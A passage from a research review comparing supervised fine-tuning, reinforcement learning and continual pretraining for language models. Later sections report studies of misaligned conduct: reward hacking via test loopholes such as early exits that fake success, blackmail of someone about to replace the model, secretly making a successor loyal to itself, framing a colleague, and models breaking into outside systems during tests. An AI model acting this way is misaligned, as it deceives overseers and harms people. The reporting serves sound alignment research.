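The source of the answers made a bigger difference. The stronger model's answers were far less useful than the RL-trained model's, even in equal numbers. This fits the evidence on forgetting, where training on text similar to a model's own output disrupted the model less. The result has limited implications for developers, because someone has to run RL before SFT can copy its results.

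About 71 percent of the examples in the largest datasets had wrong final answers. Adding them to the 39,623 correct ones improved the scores, perhaps because a wrong solution can still contain many good steps. Hou and colleagues also trained a model for three passes on the correct answers alone, using nearly as much computation as one pass over everything, and it did worse on other subjects than the model trained on everything. Kopiczko and colleagues, however, found that repeating a small set of reasoning traces worked better than a single pass over a large one. Their models were learning to finish long answers within a limit, and repetition may teach that well. Hou and colleagues were looking for transfer to other subjects.

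Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers to the rare methods those answers include. They had a language model label the techniques in each solution, such as parity arguments or the pigeonhole principle, and identified 138 of them. Larger datasets contained more of the uncommon ones. When they removed solutions that used uncommon methods, the trained model used such methods successfully 40 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 108 times after ordinary training. They also prove, for a one-layer model, that SFT carries over only to methods that are common enough in its data, while RL learns all correct methods equally. But the proof assumes that RL calculates the average reward exactly, so it doesn't cover the practical case where some correct answers never appear in the samples.

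Some of the apparent transfer is probably due to answer format. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing should score around 10 percent. After SFT on the smaller set of Qwen3-14B answers, the model scored 1.1 percent, which suggests that the grading software often couldn't find its answer. The RL-trained model scored 45.7 percent. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant on which SFT did equally badly, RL's lead over that SFT model shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0. On the remaining ten tests, the RL-trained model averages 44.7, and the model trained on the best of the small mixed datasets, which took 70 percent of its answers from the RL-trained model, averages 44.5.

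RL generalizes better than SFT when the SFT examples all use the same prompt, give answers without reasoning, or are few and come from a very different model. SFT can generalize as well as RL when the examples have varied prompts and worked reasoning, and include many answers close to the model's own.

### The pass@k test

Whether RL adds ability is a separate question, since a skill can carry over to new tasks even if the model had it all along. Researchers usually approach it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

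pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before RL, the model solves A in 10 percent of attempts and B in 2 percent. After RL, it solves A in 90 percent and never solves B. The averages over both problems are:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL looks very successful when the model gets one attempt at each problem, but the original model solves more of the test when given 100 attempts. RL has made the model more reliable on A but worse on B.

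In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama before and after RLVR on maths, coding and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the originals overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

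The starting model could already solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured how well the starting model predicted the RL-trained model's solutions to two competition problems. It predicted them about as well as the more typical of its own solutions, so RL seemed to be choosing among ways of reasoning the model already had. Two problems are a small sample for such a broad conclusion, though the pass@k curves cover far more problems.

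Several remedies had little effect. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of eight helped slightly. Making the RL-trained model's answers more random, until they were as varied as the original model's, also helped but didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty widened the gap, leaving pass@1 similar but pass@128 much lower. The usual KL penalty gives little weight to answers that the model has almost stopped giving.

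SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and the resulting model beat the original at every k. The solutions supplied ways of reasoning that the original model seldom or never produced by itself. Yue and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to current RLVR methods and suggest that better exploration, longer training or interaction over many turns might change it.

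### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high pass@k can overstate what a model can do. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts, and language models guess better than random. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another language model judged each solution's reasoning several times.

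Under this stricter measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. RL's advantage was much less clear on two easier maths tests, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the RL training problems.

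They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose a quarter of a model's solutions to a problem are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer 80 percent of the time, and flawed ones 20 percent. The average score is then

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

Sound solutions score 0.45 above the average and flawed ones 0.15 below it, so RL shifts probability towards sound reasoning without checking individual steps. However, 43 percent of the rewarded answers in this example still rest on flawed reasoning. If flawed reasoning succeeds more often than sound reasoning, perhaps because the model has memorised a shortcut, RL shifts probability towards the flawed reasoning instead. During a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to answer most of the easier problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions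 still contained errors.

The objection weakens the case against RL on competition maths but doesn't remove it. Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem and read solutions by hand. On the hardest school maths problems that each model could solve, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the RL-trained one. On AIME 2024 the figures were five of six and four of six, leaving out one unclear case. They saw the same crossing curves in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are very unlikely. The argument about average scores also depends on the model already producing some sound solutions. It explains how RL makes them more common, which is compatible with the view that RL sharpens abilities the model already has.

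### Moving the limit with a few examples

Ordinary RLVR learns nothing from problems on which every sampled answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this with a small amount of SFT. They repeat three steps for three rounds:

1. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and note how many attempts the model needs before it succeeds.
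2. They choose ten problems that take the model slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that lie just beyond 256. A teacher model writes detailed solutions to these 20, and the model trains on them with SFT.
3. They run GRPO on a range of problems near the model's current limit, including enough easier ones for some answers to earn a reward.

Across five models and three maths tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. One of its largest gains was for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, where the curriculum raised pass@256 from 73.6 to 88.0 percent and ordinary RLVR lowered it to 55.4 percent. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

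Some of the starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for reasoning, scored zero on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7 percent with 256 attempts, even though Wen and colleagues had trusted the same model to judge solutions to AIME problems. Its answers may have run past the length limit, or the grading software may have misread them. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish and format an answer. The paper's count of unsolved problems also doesn't match its percentages for some models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

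The results also don't show that RL moved the limit by itself. Each round begins with a teacher's solutions, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on those solutions. The most likely explanation is that SFT introduces a way of solving a problem and RL then makes it dependable.

### Controlling everything a model has seen

It is hard to tell whether models such as Qwen already had a skill before further training, because outsiders don't know what was in their pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial maths problems. Software generated each problem from a diagram of quantities and the calculations connecting them, then turned it into a story, for example about animals in a zoo. The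 number of calculations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess at the final answer did not count.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten calculations, then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 calculations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not bring the same gains.

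Another experiment changed the stories instead of the length. The models were pretrained on problems of up to 20 calculations in one setting, plus a few two-calculation problems in a second setting. If the second setting made up 0.1 percent of the data or less, RL couldn't transfer the longer calculations to it. At 1 percent, RL succeeded even on 20-calculation problems in the second setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Many of the correct solutions to the longer problems had a different structure from those in the first setting, so the models weren't just reusing old solutions with the nouns changed.

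The third experiment divided a fixed amount of computation between midtraining, which showed the model full solutions, and RL. Both used problems with 11 to 14 calculations. To compare the computation each used, Zhang and colleagues counted each token in an RL answer as about 1.7 midtraining tokens. Midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems, those with 15 to 20 calculations. On problems like the training ones, the model did better when most of the computation went to midtraining, with a little RL at the end. On the hardest problems, it did best with a short midtraining stage followed by a lot of RL.

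Continual pretraining therefore helps teach skills as well as facts. It can supply solutions that the model would rarely produce on its own, and RL can then build on them. However, the models were tiny and trained only on this kind of arithmetic, so the 1 percent threshold and the best division of computation probably won't hold for large models trained on ordinary text.

Experiments with chess models of 5 million to 1 billion weights support the same conclusion. On easy puzzles, RL raised the probability of moves that the models already tended to play, while on hard puzzles it produced moves that had been nearly absent before.

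### When sharpening becomes a new ability

Much of the difficulty in this dispute comes from the word "absent". A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so with enough attempts even randomly chosen tokens would eventually form a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to numbers of attempts that people could realistically make. A "new ability" then has to mean that the model can now solve a problem in a realistic number of attempts when previously it could not, and small improvements can add up to that.

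Suppose a problem takes several steps, and the model gets each one right independently with a probability of 60 percent. RL then raises this to 90 percent:

| Steps in the problem | pass@1, before and after | pass@128, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% and 59% | 100% and 100% |
| 12 | 0.2% and 28% | 24% and 100% |
| 20 | 0.004% and 12% | 0.5% and 100% |

This calculation reproduces much of what Zhang and colleagues found. On short problems, pass@1 rises while pass@128 has no room to improve. On long problems, a model that almost never succeeded now succeeds regularly, although RL has only made it better at steps it could already take. The calculation also shows why the choice of training problems matters. Before RL, a group of eight answers to a 12-step problem has a 1.7 percent chance of containing a correct one, so a large run will produce some to reinforce. For a 20-step problem,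 the chance is 0.03 percent, and almost all the computation would be wasted.

As Yue and colleagues argue, RL therefore adds little on the kinds of problems that pretraining covered well, if the starting model already solves most of them within a few hundred attempts. It barely increases the number of problems solved when the model gets many attempts at each one, and it can make rare solutions disappear. Their opponents are right that RL can teach a model to solve longer or harder problems, provided that the model has learned the individual steps and sometimes combines them correctly. If the model lacks a necessary step, RL has nothing to reinforce, and developers have to supply the step through documents, example answers or a teacher.

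How much the loss of rare solutions matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1, but a developer who can automatically check thousands of candidate programs may get more from a model that has a lower pass@1 but solves more problems over many attempts.

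## Which route shapes how a model behaves and what it seems to value?

Each route can change how a model treats people, whether it cheats and which opinions it expresses. SFT has had the most dependable effect in experiments so far. Continual pretraining on documents about AI behaviour changes a model's answers in situations like those the documents describe, but much of the effect can disappear after more training. The effect of RL varies most because it depends on what the scoring happens to reward. Every route also teaches habits that developers didn't intend, and these often remain after developers delete the examples that seem to cause them.

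A model's "values" here are the choices and opinions that appear in its answers. The experiments don't show whether anything more lies behind them.

### Stories about good and bad AI

The web contains many stories, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model trained on this text might predict that an AI assistant behaves badly, and then behave that way when it plays the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the data was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and the documents give its reasons.

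The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
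| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence for harm from the other documents is much weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so 51 percent may only mean that the model had no preference.

The benefit persisted after SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's data. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of AI behaving well chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on examples of AI behaving badly also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour early in training may make it easier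 for post-training to target that behaviour.

Developers can add the documents late. One model was trained on them only in a final stage of continual pretraining, which used 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and 500 million of replayed text. After post-training, it chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had about ten times as many synthetic documents spread throughout its training. The documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

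Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions and didn't try RL. They also couldn't afford to repeat the pretraining runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test with a more capable model and more realistic training. The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

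On the original two-option scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the earlier study. The differences were even smaller on scenarios without matching documents.

The models trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same on five of seven more realistic chat tests. On the other two, the model trained on documents about aligned AI was less likely to blackmail someone who was about to replace it, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AI gave better answers to dilemmas about human well-being. The researchers also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these agent tests, the three models' scores didn't differ significantly.

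On every chat test, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI safety may matter more than what the AI does in the stories. This is plausible, but the experiment had no copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text, so the subject of the documents may not be the reason. Further RL made a bigger difference than the documents. Scores improved during RL on every chat test except the one for blackmail, although the rewards had nothing to do with safety.

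OpenAI calls the results preliminary and lists several limits. The researchers tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents added earlier in pretraining might have a more lasting effect. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without making them behave better elsewhere.

The two studies are compatible, because they agree on scenarios close to the documents and Tice and colleagues didn't test any that were much further away. The models also differed in size, training and whether they reasoned before answering, so it isn't clear how much of the fading RL caused.

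### Knowing a trait and showing it

In an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared midtraining on documents with SFT on example answers as ways of giving Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. For midtraining, they generated blog posts, emails, Reddit threads and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. For SFT, they put a description of the relevant trait in the prompt of a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had it answer requests for difficult advice. They removed the description before training Flash on the answers, so Flash had to learn to show the trait without being told to.

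They tested the trained models in situations unlike the training data. In one test, another model played a therapy client with delusions and tried over several turns to get Gemini to confirm them. In others, the model had tools and was under pressure to break rules, or faced an adaptive opponent that tried to draw out violations of a particular trait. SFT improved the results on every test, though the size of the improvement varied. Midtraining helped on most tests and often added to the benefit of SFT.

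Midtraining was much better than the other method at teaching the model to list the traits when asked about important values. But the team's early midtrained models could name traits that they didn't reliably show in conversation. Similarly, models could state the invented facts but not apply them after repetitive training.

SFT also had side effects. To teach the model when to ask for more information, the team wrote examples in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Nearly every example called for clarification, so the model had little chance to learn when not to ask for it. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped prevent such problems.

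The comparison favours SFT partly because it was easier to get right. The team spent weeks on midtraining runs that damaged the model's abilities, and they didn't test their later changes separately to find out which ones fixed the problem. They also tried a variant of DPO, which was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable.

### Which opinions a model expresses

SFT can also change a model's opinions unintentionally. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

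Two common SFT datasets shifted a model's answers about immigration in different directions, though neither was designed to teach political views. WildChat contains real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model that often gave neutral answers. Training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left that of a neutral one almost unchanged. These shifts match the datasets, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

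Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on two popular preference datasets, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They report little or no change in the models' opinions, though some of the changes they measured were larger. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that preference data usually has little effect because the better and worse answers in a pair tend to express the same opinion and differ mainly in style. To test this, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answer as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO not at all. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO again changed almost nothing. They attribute PPO's results to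 its KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examines how easily later training can reverse an opinion. The researchers took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mixtures ranging from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's. On questions covered by the training, the more common side made up a larger share of the models' answers than of the training data. This can happen when a model always gives its most likely answer, because a small lead in probability then decides every reply. But the models' probabilities also favoured the more common side more than the data did. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and nearly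 absent when the models reasoned before answering.

The researchers then took eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that agreed with Democrats between 0 and 99 percent of the time and tried to bring each back to an even balance. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture of answers always worked. DPO kept more of the original lean, and the most one-sided versions needed data mostly from the opposing side. GRPO couldn't rebalance some versions with any mixture, probably because those versions never gave the other side's answer, so there was nothing to reinforce.

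### Bad examples on one subject

SFT on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained on code with hidden security flaws sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power or society. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from losing the ability to refuse, because a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for harmful help.

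*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments that produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. A change that small is unlikely to contain separate instructions for every subject. The effect is easier to explain if the base model already represents something like "an assistant that gives harmful advice" and training makes that behaviour more likely.

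The effect can be small. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on insecure code, its average rate of misaligned behaviour across several tests rose by about 4 percentage points. The rate barely changed on Betley and colleagues' own questions, which the researchers suspect may be typical of smaller open models.

The model's state before training seems to affect where the bad behaviour appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted how well a model would behave on particular questions after narrow training, using only its internal activations on those questions before training. If the same bad examples affect different starting models differently, checking the examples alone won't reveal all their effects.

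### Learning to cheat on tests

RL can cause bad behavior to spread in a similar way. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used RL to train models on coding tasks whose tests had loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes (known as reward hacking) also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to coding.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their tasks had three loopholes. One let a program stop early with a signal that usually means success, so the tests never ran. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as using the right answer format.

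In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway in most runs. In another, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 documents describing the loopholes, then ran SFT and RL without mentioning them in the prompt. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the cheating Olmo models behaved badly afterwards:

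| Model | Average over six tests | Betley and colleagues' questions | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt describes loopholes | 4.0% | 2.1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt describes loopholes | 6.4% | 1.2% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

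(The two prompt runs shown had no KL penalty.)

Most of the bad behaviour came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. The results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. The documents made the 32B model behave worse before RL began, so RL wasn't the only cause. The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in an otherwise identical run without loopholes. The experiment therefore confirms that learned cheating can spread, but gives no reliable estimate of how often it does.

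MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that how far the misbehavior spread depended on how the prompt described the cheating. If the prompt said that using the loopholes was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but behaved better elsewhere. The rewarded action is the same in both cases, but permission makes it a way of following instructions rather than breaking them.

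Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain the technique in terms of probability in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. A prompt that asks for an unwanted behaviour already makes the behaviour more likely, so training has less to change in the model itself. Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 when it has permission. In the toy model with one weight, the push from SFT on an example of cheating is one minus the probability of cheating, or 0.98 without permission and 0.5 with it. Developers remove the permission before people use the model. This argument depends on the model tying the behaviour to the prompt, which training doesn't guarantee.

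Golechha and colleagues tested six versions of the prompt, some allowing or encouraging cheating and others forbidding it. The model learned to cheat with all six, fastest when the prompt encouraged it. But on two of the tests, the highest rates of bad behaviour came with prompts meant to prevent the spread, contrary to the original result. In reply to a reader, they agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much from. Bhalla and colleagues also had mixed results. The technique suppressed traits they had planted in the data but didn't consistently improve refusals of harmful requests.

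It is unclear how much RL affects how commercial models behave. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), another update from Google DeepMind, compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The released and SFT-only versions behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team warns against assuming that this holds for other companies' models. The result also doesn't show that RL is unimportant, because the answers used for SFT often come from an earlier model that went through RL, and a model trained on those answers can pick up the earlier model's habits.

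RL may have improved the conduct of Claude models, according to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which the models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had discounted evidence that those systems were real. Such biased reasoning has become less common in newer Claude models, and Anthropic hypothesizes that changes to its RL and alignment training environments are the reason.

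### Unintended lessons in preference data

A preference pair shows which answer is better but not why. If the better answers often use more bold type, the model can learn to use bold type. Bhalla and colleagues looked for patterns like this in Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the better answers than in the worse ones.

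They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO on Dolci to see whether these differences predicted what the model would learn. Across the whole dataset, the differences explained 90 percent of the variation in how the features changed during DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts were less accurate, at 58 percent, probably because some kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

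DPO made the model use more bold type, emojis and tables in its answers. It also made the model comply with more harmful requests, because some of the preference pairs favoured answers that complied. The same happened with three other models of up to 70 billion weights. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO reduced refusals in general without making the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

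Other changes in behavior appeared only on certain subjects. After DPO, the Llama model was more willing to praise users' speculative physics theories, more likely to write fan fiction with disturbing content, and better at naming the benchmark that a test question came from. In answers about sensitive personal problems, it included more links to sources of help, but nearly all the links were invented.

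Having found a lesson, developers can try to remove it. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward,

new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the unwanted feature

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed, the same formula encourages a feature, and this was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding many unnecessary ones. The subject-specific habits were harder to remove. The best method for each habit reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the disturbing fan fiction failed, perhaps because the SFT data contained far more of it than the preference data did.

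### When deleting the examples isn't enough

Training data can pass on a trait even when no example seems to be about that trait. Liu, Xu and colleagues had Llama models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answer 5,000 questions from standard tests of maths, knowledge or common sense. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller model's opinions shifted towards those of the model that had produced the answers, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

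Google DeepMind investigated how this happens in a further 2026 update by studying two odd habits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it often resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team ran SFT on the base version of Flash with 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash developed both habits. When the team used the original answers, written by models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, the habits were largely absent. The prompts were identical, so the difference had to come from the answers.

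The team then looked at the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the original ones removed the confusion about the year, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play, perhaps because Gemini blackmails people in the scenario as part of playing a role.

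Filters may miss milder signs of the habit in the remaining answers. Or the model may infer during training what sort of assistant would have written all of the data, and adopt that assistant's other habits too. Either would explain why deletion fails. After deletion, the model still learns how to behave from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas a replacement shows it a different way to behave. The team couldn't establish which explanation is right. A single hidden "Gemini personality" seems unlikely, because a third habit, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended much more on the prompts than on which model had written the answers.

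## Can all three routes be written as maximising a reward?

Of the three routes, only RL uses a reward in practice, but every SFT step has the same gradient as an RL step with a particular reward. If the objective also includes a KL penalty, a model produced by any of the routes is the best possible policy for some reward. Several research groups have used these results to argue that SFT and RL are one kind of training, and have built new methods on the idea. The mathematics is well supported, but it isn't enough to determine which of the new methods should work.

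### SFT as a policy gradient

With R(y) as the score of answer y, the policy gradient is

gradient of J = sum over y of π(y | x) × R(y) × gradient of log π(y | x)

Each SFT step follows the gradient of log π(y* | x), where y* is the example answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the two gradients equal by choosing this reward:

R(y) = 1/π(y | x) if y is the example answer, and 0 otherwise

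All the other answers then drop out of the sum. In the remaining term, π(y* | x) cancels with 1/π(y* | x), which leaves the SFT gradient.

The reward is 2 if the model gives the example a probability of 0.5, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. In the second case, the model would write the example only once in 100 samples on average, and the reward of 100 exactly offsets that.

A plain reward of 1 for matching the example gives a different gradient. Nothing cancels the probability, and π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π. The plain reward therefore trains the model to raise the example's probability, while SFT trains it to raise the logarithm of that probability. In the toy model with one weight, the average pushes are:

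| Current probability of the example | Reward that reproduces SFT | Push from SFT | Push from a plain reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The two objectives can also lead to different final models. Suppose 70 percent of the example answers to a prompt are A and 30 percent are B. SFT brings the model's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3. If the only reward is for matching a randomly chosen example, the average reward is 0.7 × π(A) + 0.3 × π(B), which is highest when the model always answers A.

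Jiang and colleagues call SFT a special case of RL, as does *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026). This is correct only if the reward includes the factor 1/π, which changes after every update.

### Removing the factor

Wu and colleagues consider this factor a flaw, because it gives so much weight to improbable examples. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability p, which the software treats as a fixed number when it computes the gradient:

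loss = −(sum over answer tokens of p × log π(token | prompt, earlier answer tokens))

This turns the SFT gradient into the gradient for a plain reward, one token at a time, and takes a single changed line of code. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with written solutions. These are their average scores on five maths tests:

| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
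|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

DFT outperformed SFT at all four learning rates tested on the smallest Qwen model. On factual questions, however, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. Based on the table of pushes, this is probably because a model learning an unfamiliar fact has to produce tokens it now gives a very low probability, and at a probability of 0.01 DFT pushes only a hundredth as hard as SFT. The factor that looks like a flaw in the reward also lets SFT teach a model something it would almost never have written.

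The explanation for DFT's success in maths is less secure. Wu and colleagues argue that SFT is unstable because 1/π grows without limit as the probability falls. But the chance of sampling the example falls in the same proportion, and SFT doesn't sample. In the toy model, SFT's push never exceeds 1. DFT does change the balance between tokens, since it gives little weight to improbable ones. After DFT, more of the training tokens had either very high or very low probabilities, and those with the lowest were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Giving little weight to small differences in wording may well help a model that can already do most of the mathematics.

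The derivation also concerns whole answers, while DFT works on single tokens. Wu and colleagues tested a version closer to the derivation, which weighted each example by the probability of its whole answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 15.8, about the same as before training, because the probability of a long answer is so small that the loss almost vanished.

Gan and colleagues repeated the comparison of DFT with SFT, using training problems from the same source. DFT scored higher in 15 of 18 comparisons across three models, but by smaller margins than before. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH test, they report 60.7 percent after SFT and 64.4 percent after DFT. Wu and colleagues reported 43.8 and 64.9 percent on a 500-problem subset of that test. The DFT scores are nearly the same, so most of the difference between the two papers' results comes from the SFT scores.

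Gan and colleagues' own method, GFT, removes the factor only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold. It also groups example answers, a stronger model's answers and the model's own answers together, and gives each an advantage based on its score, as GRPO does. GFT averaged 54.9 across the six tests, compared with 49.7 for DFT, 49.4 for GRPO and 46.8 for SFT.

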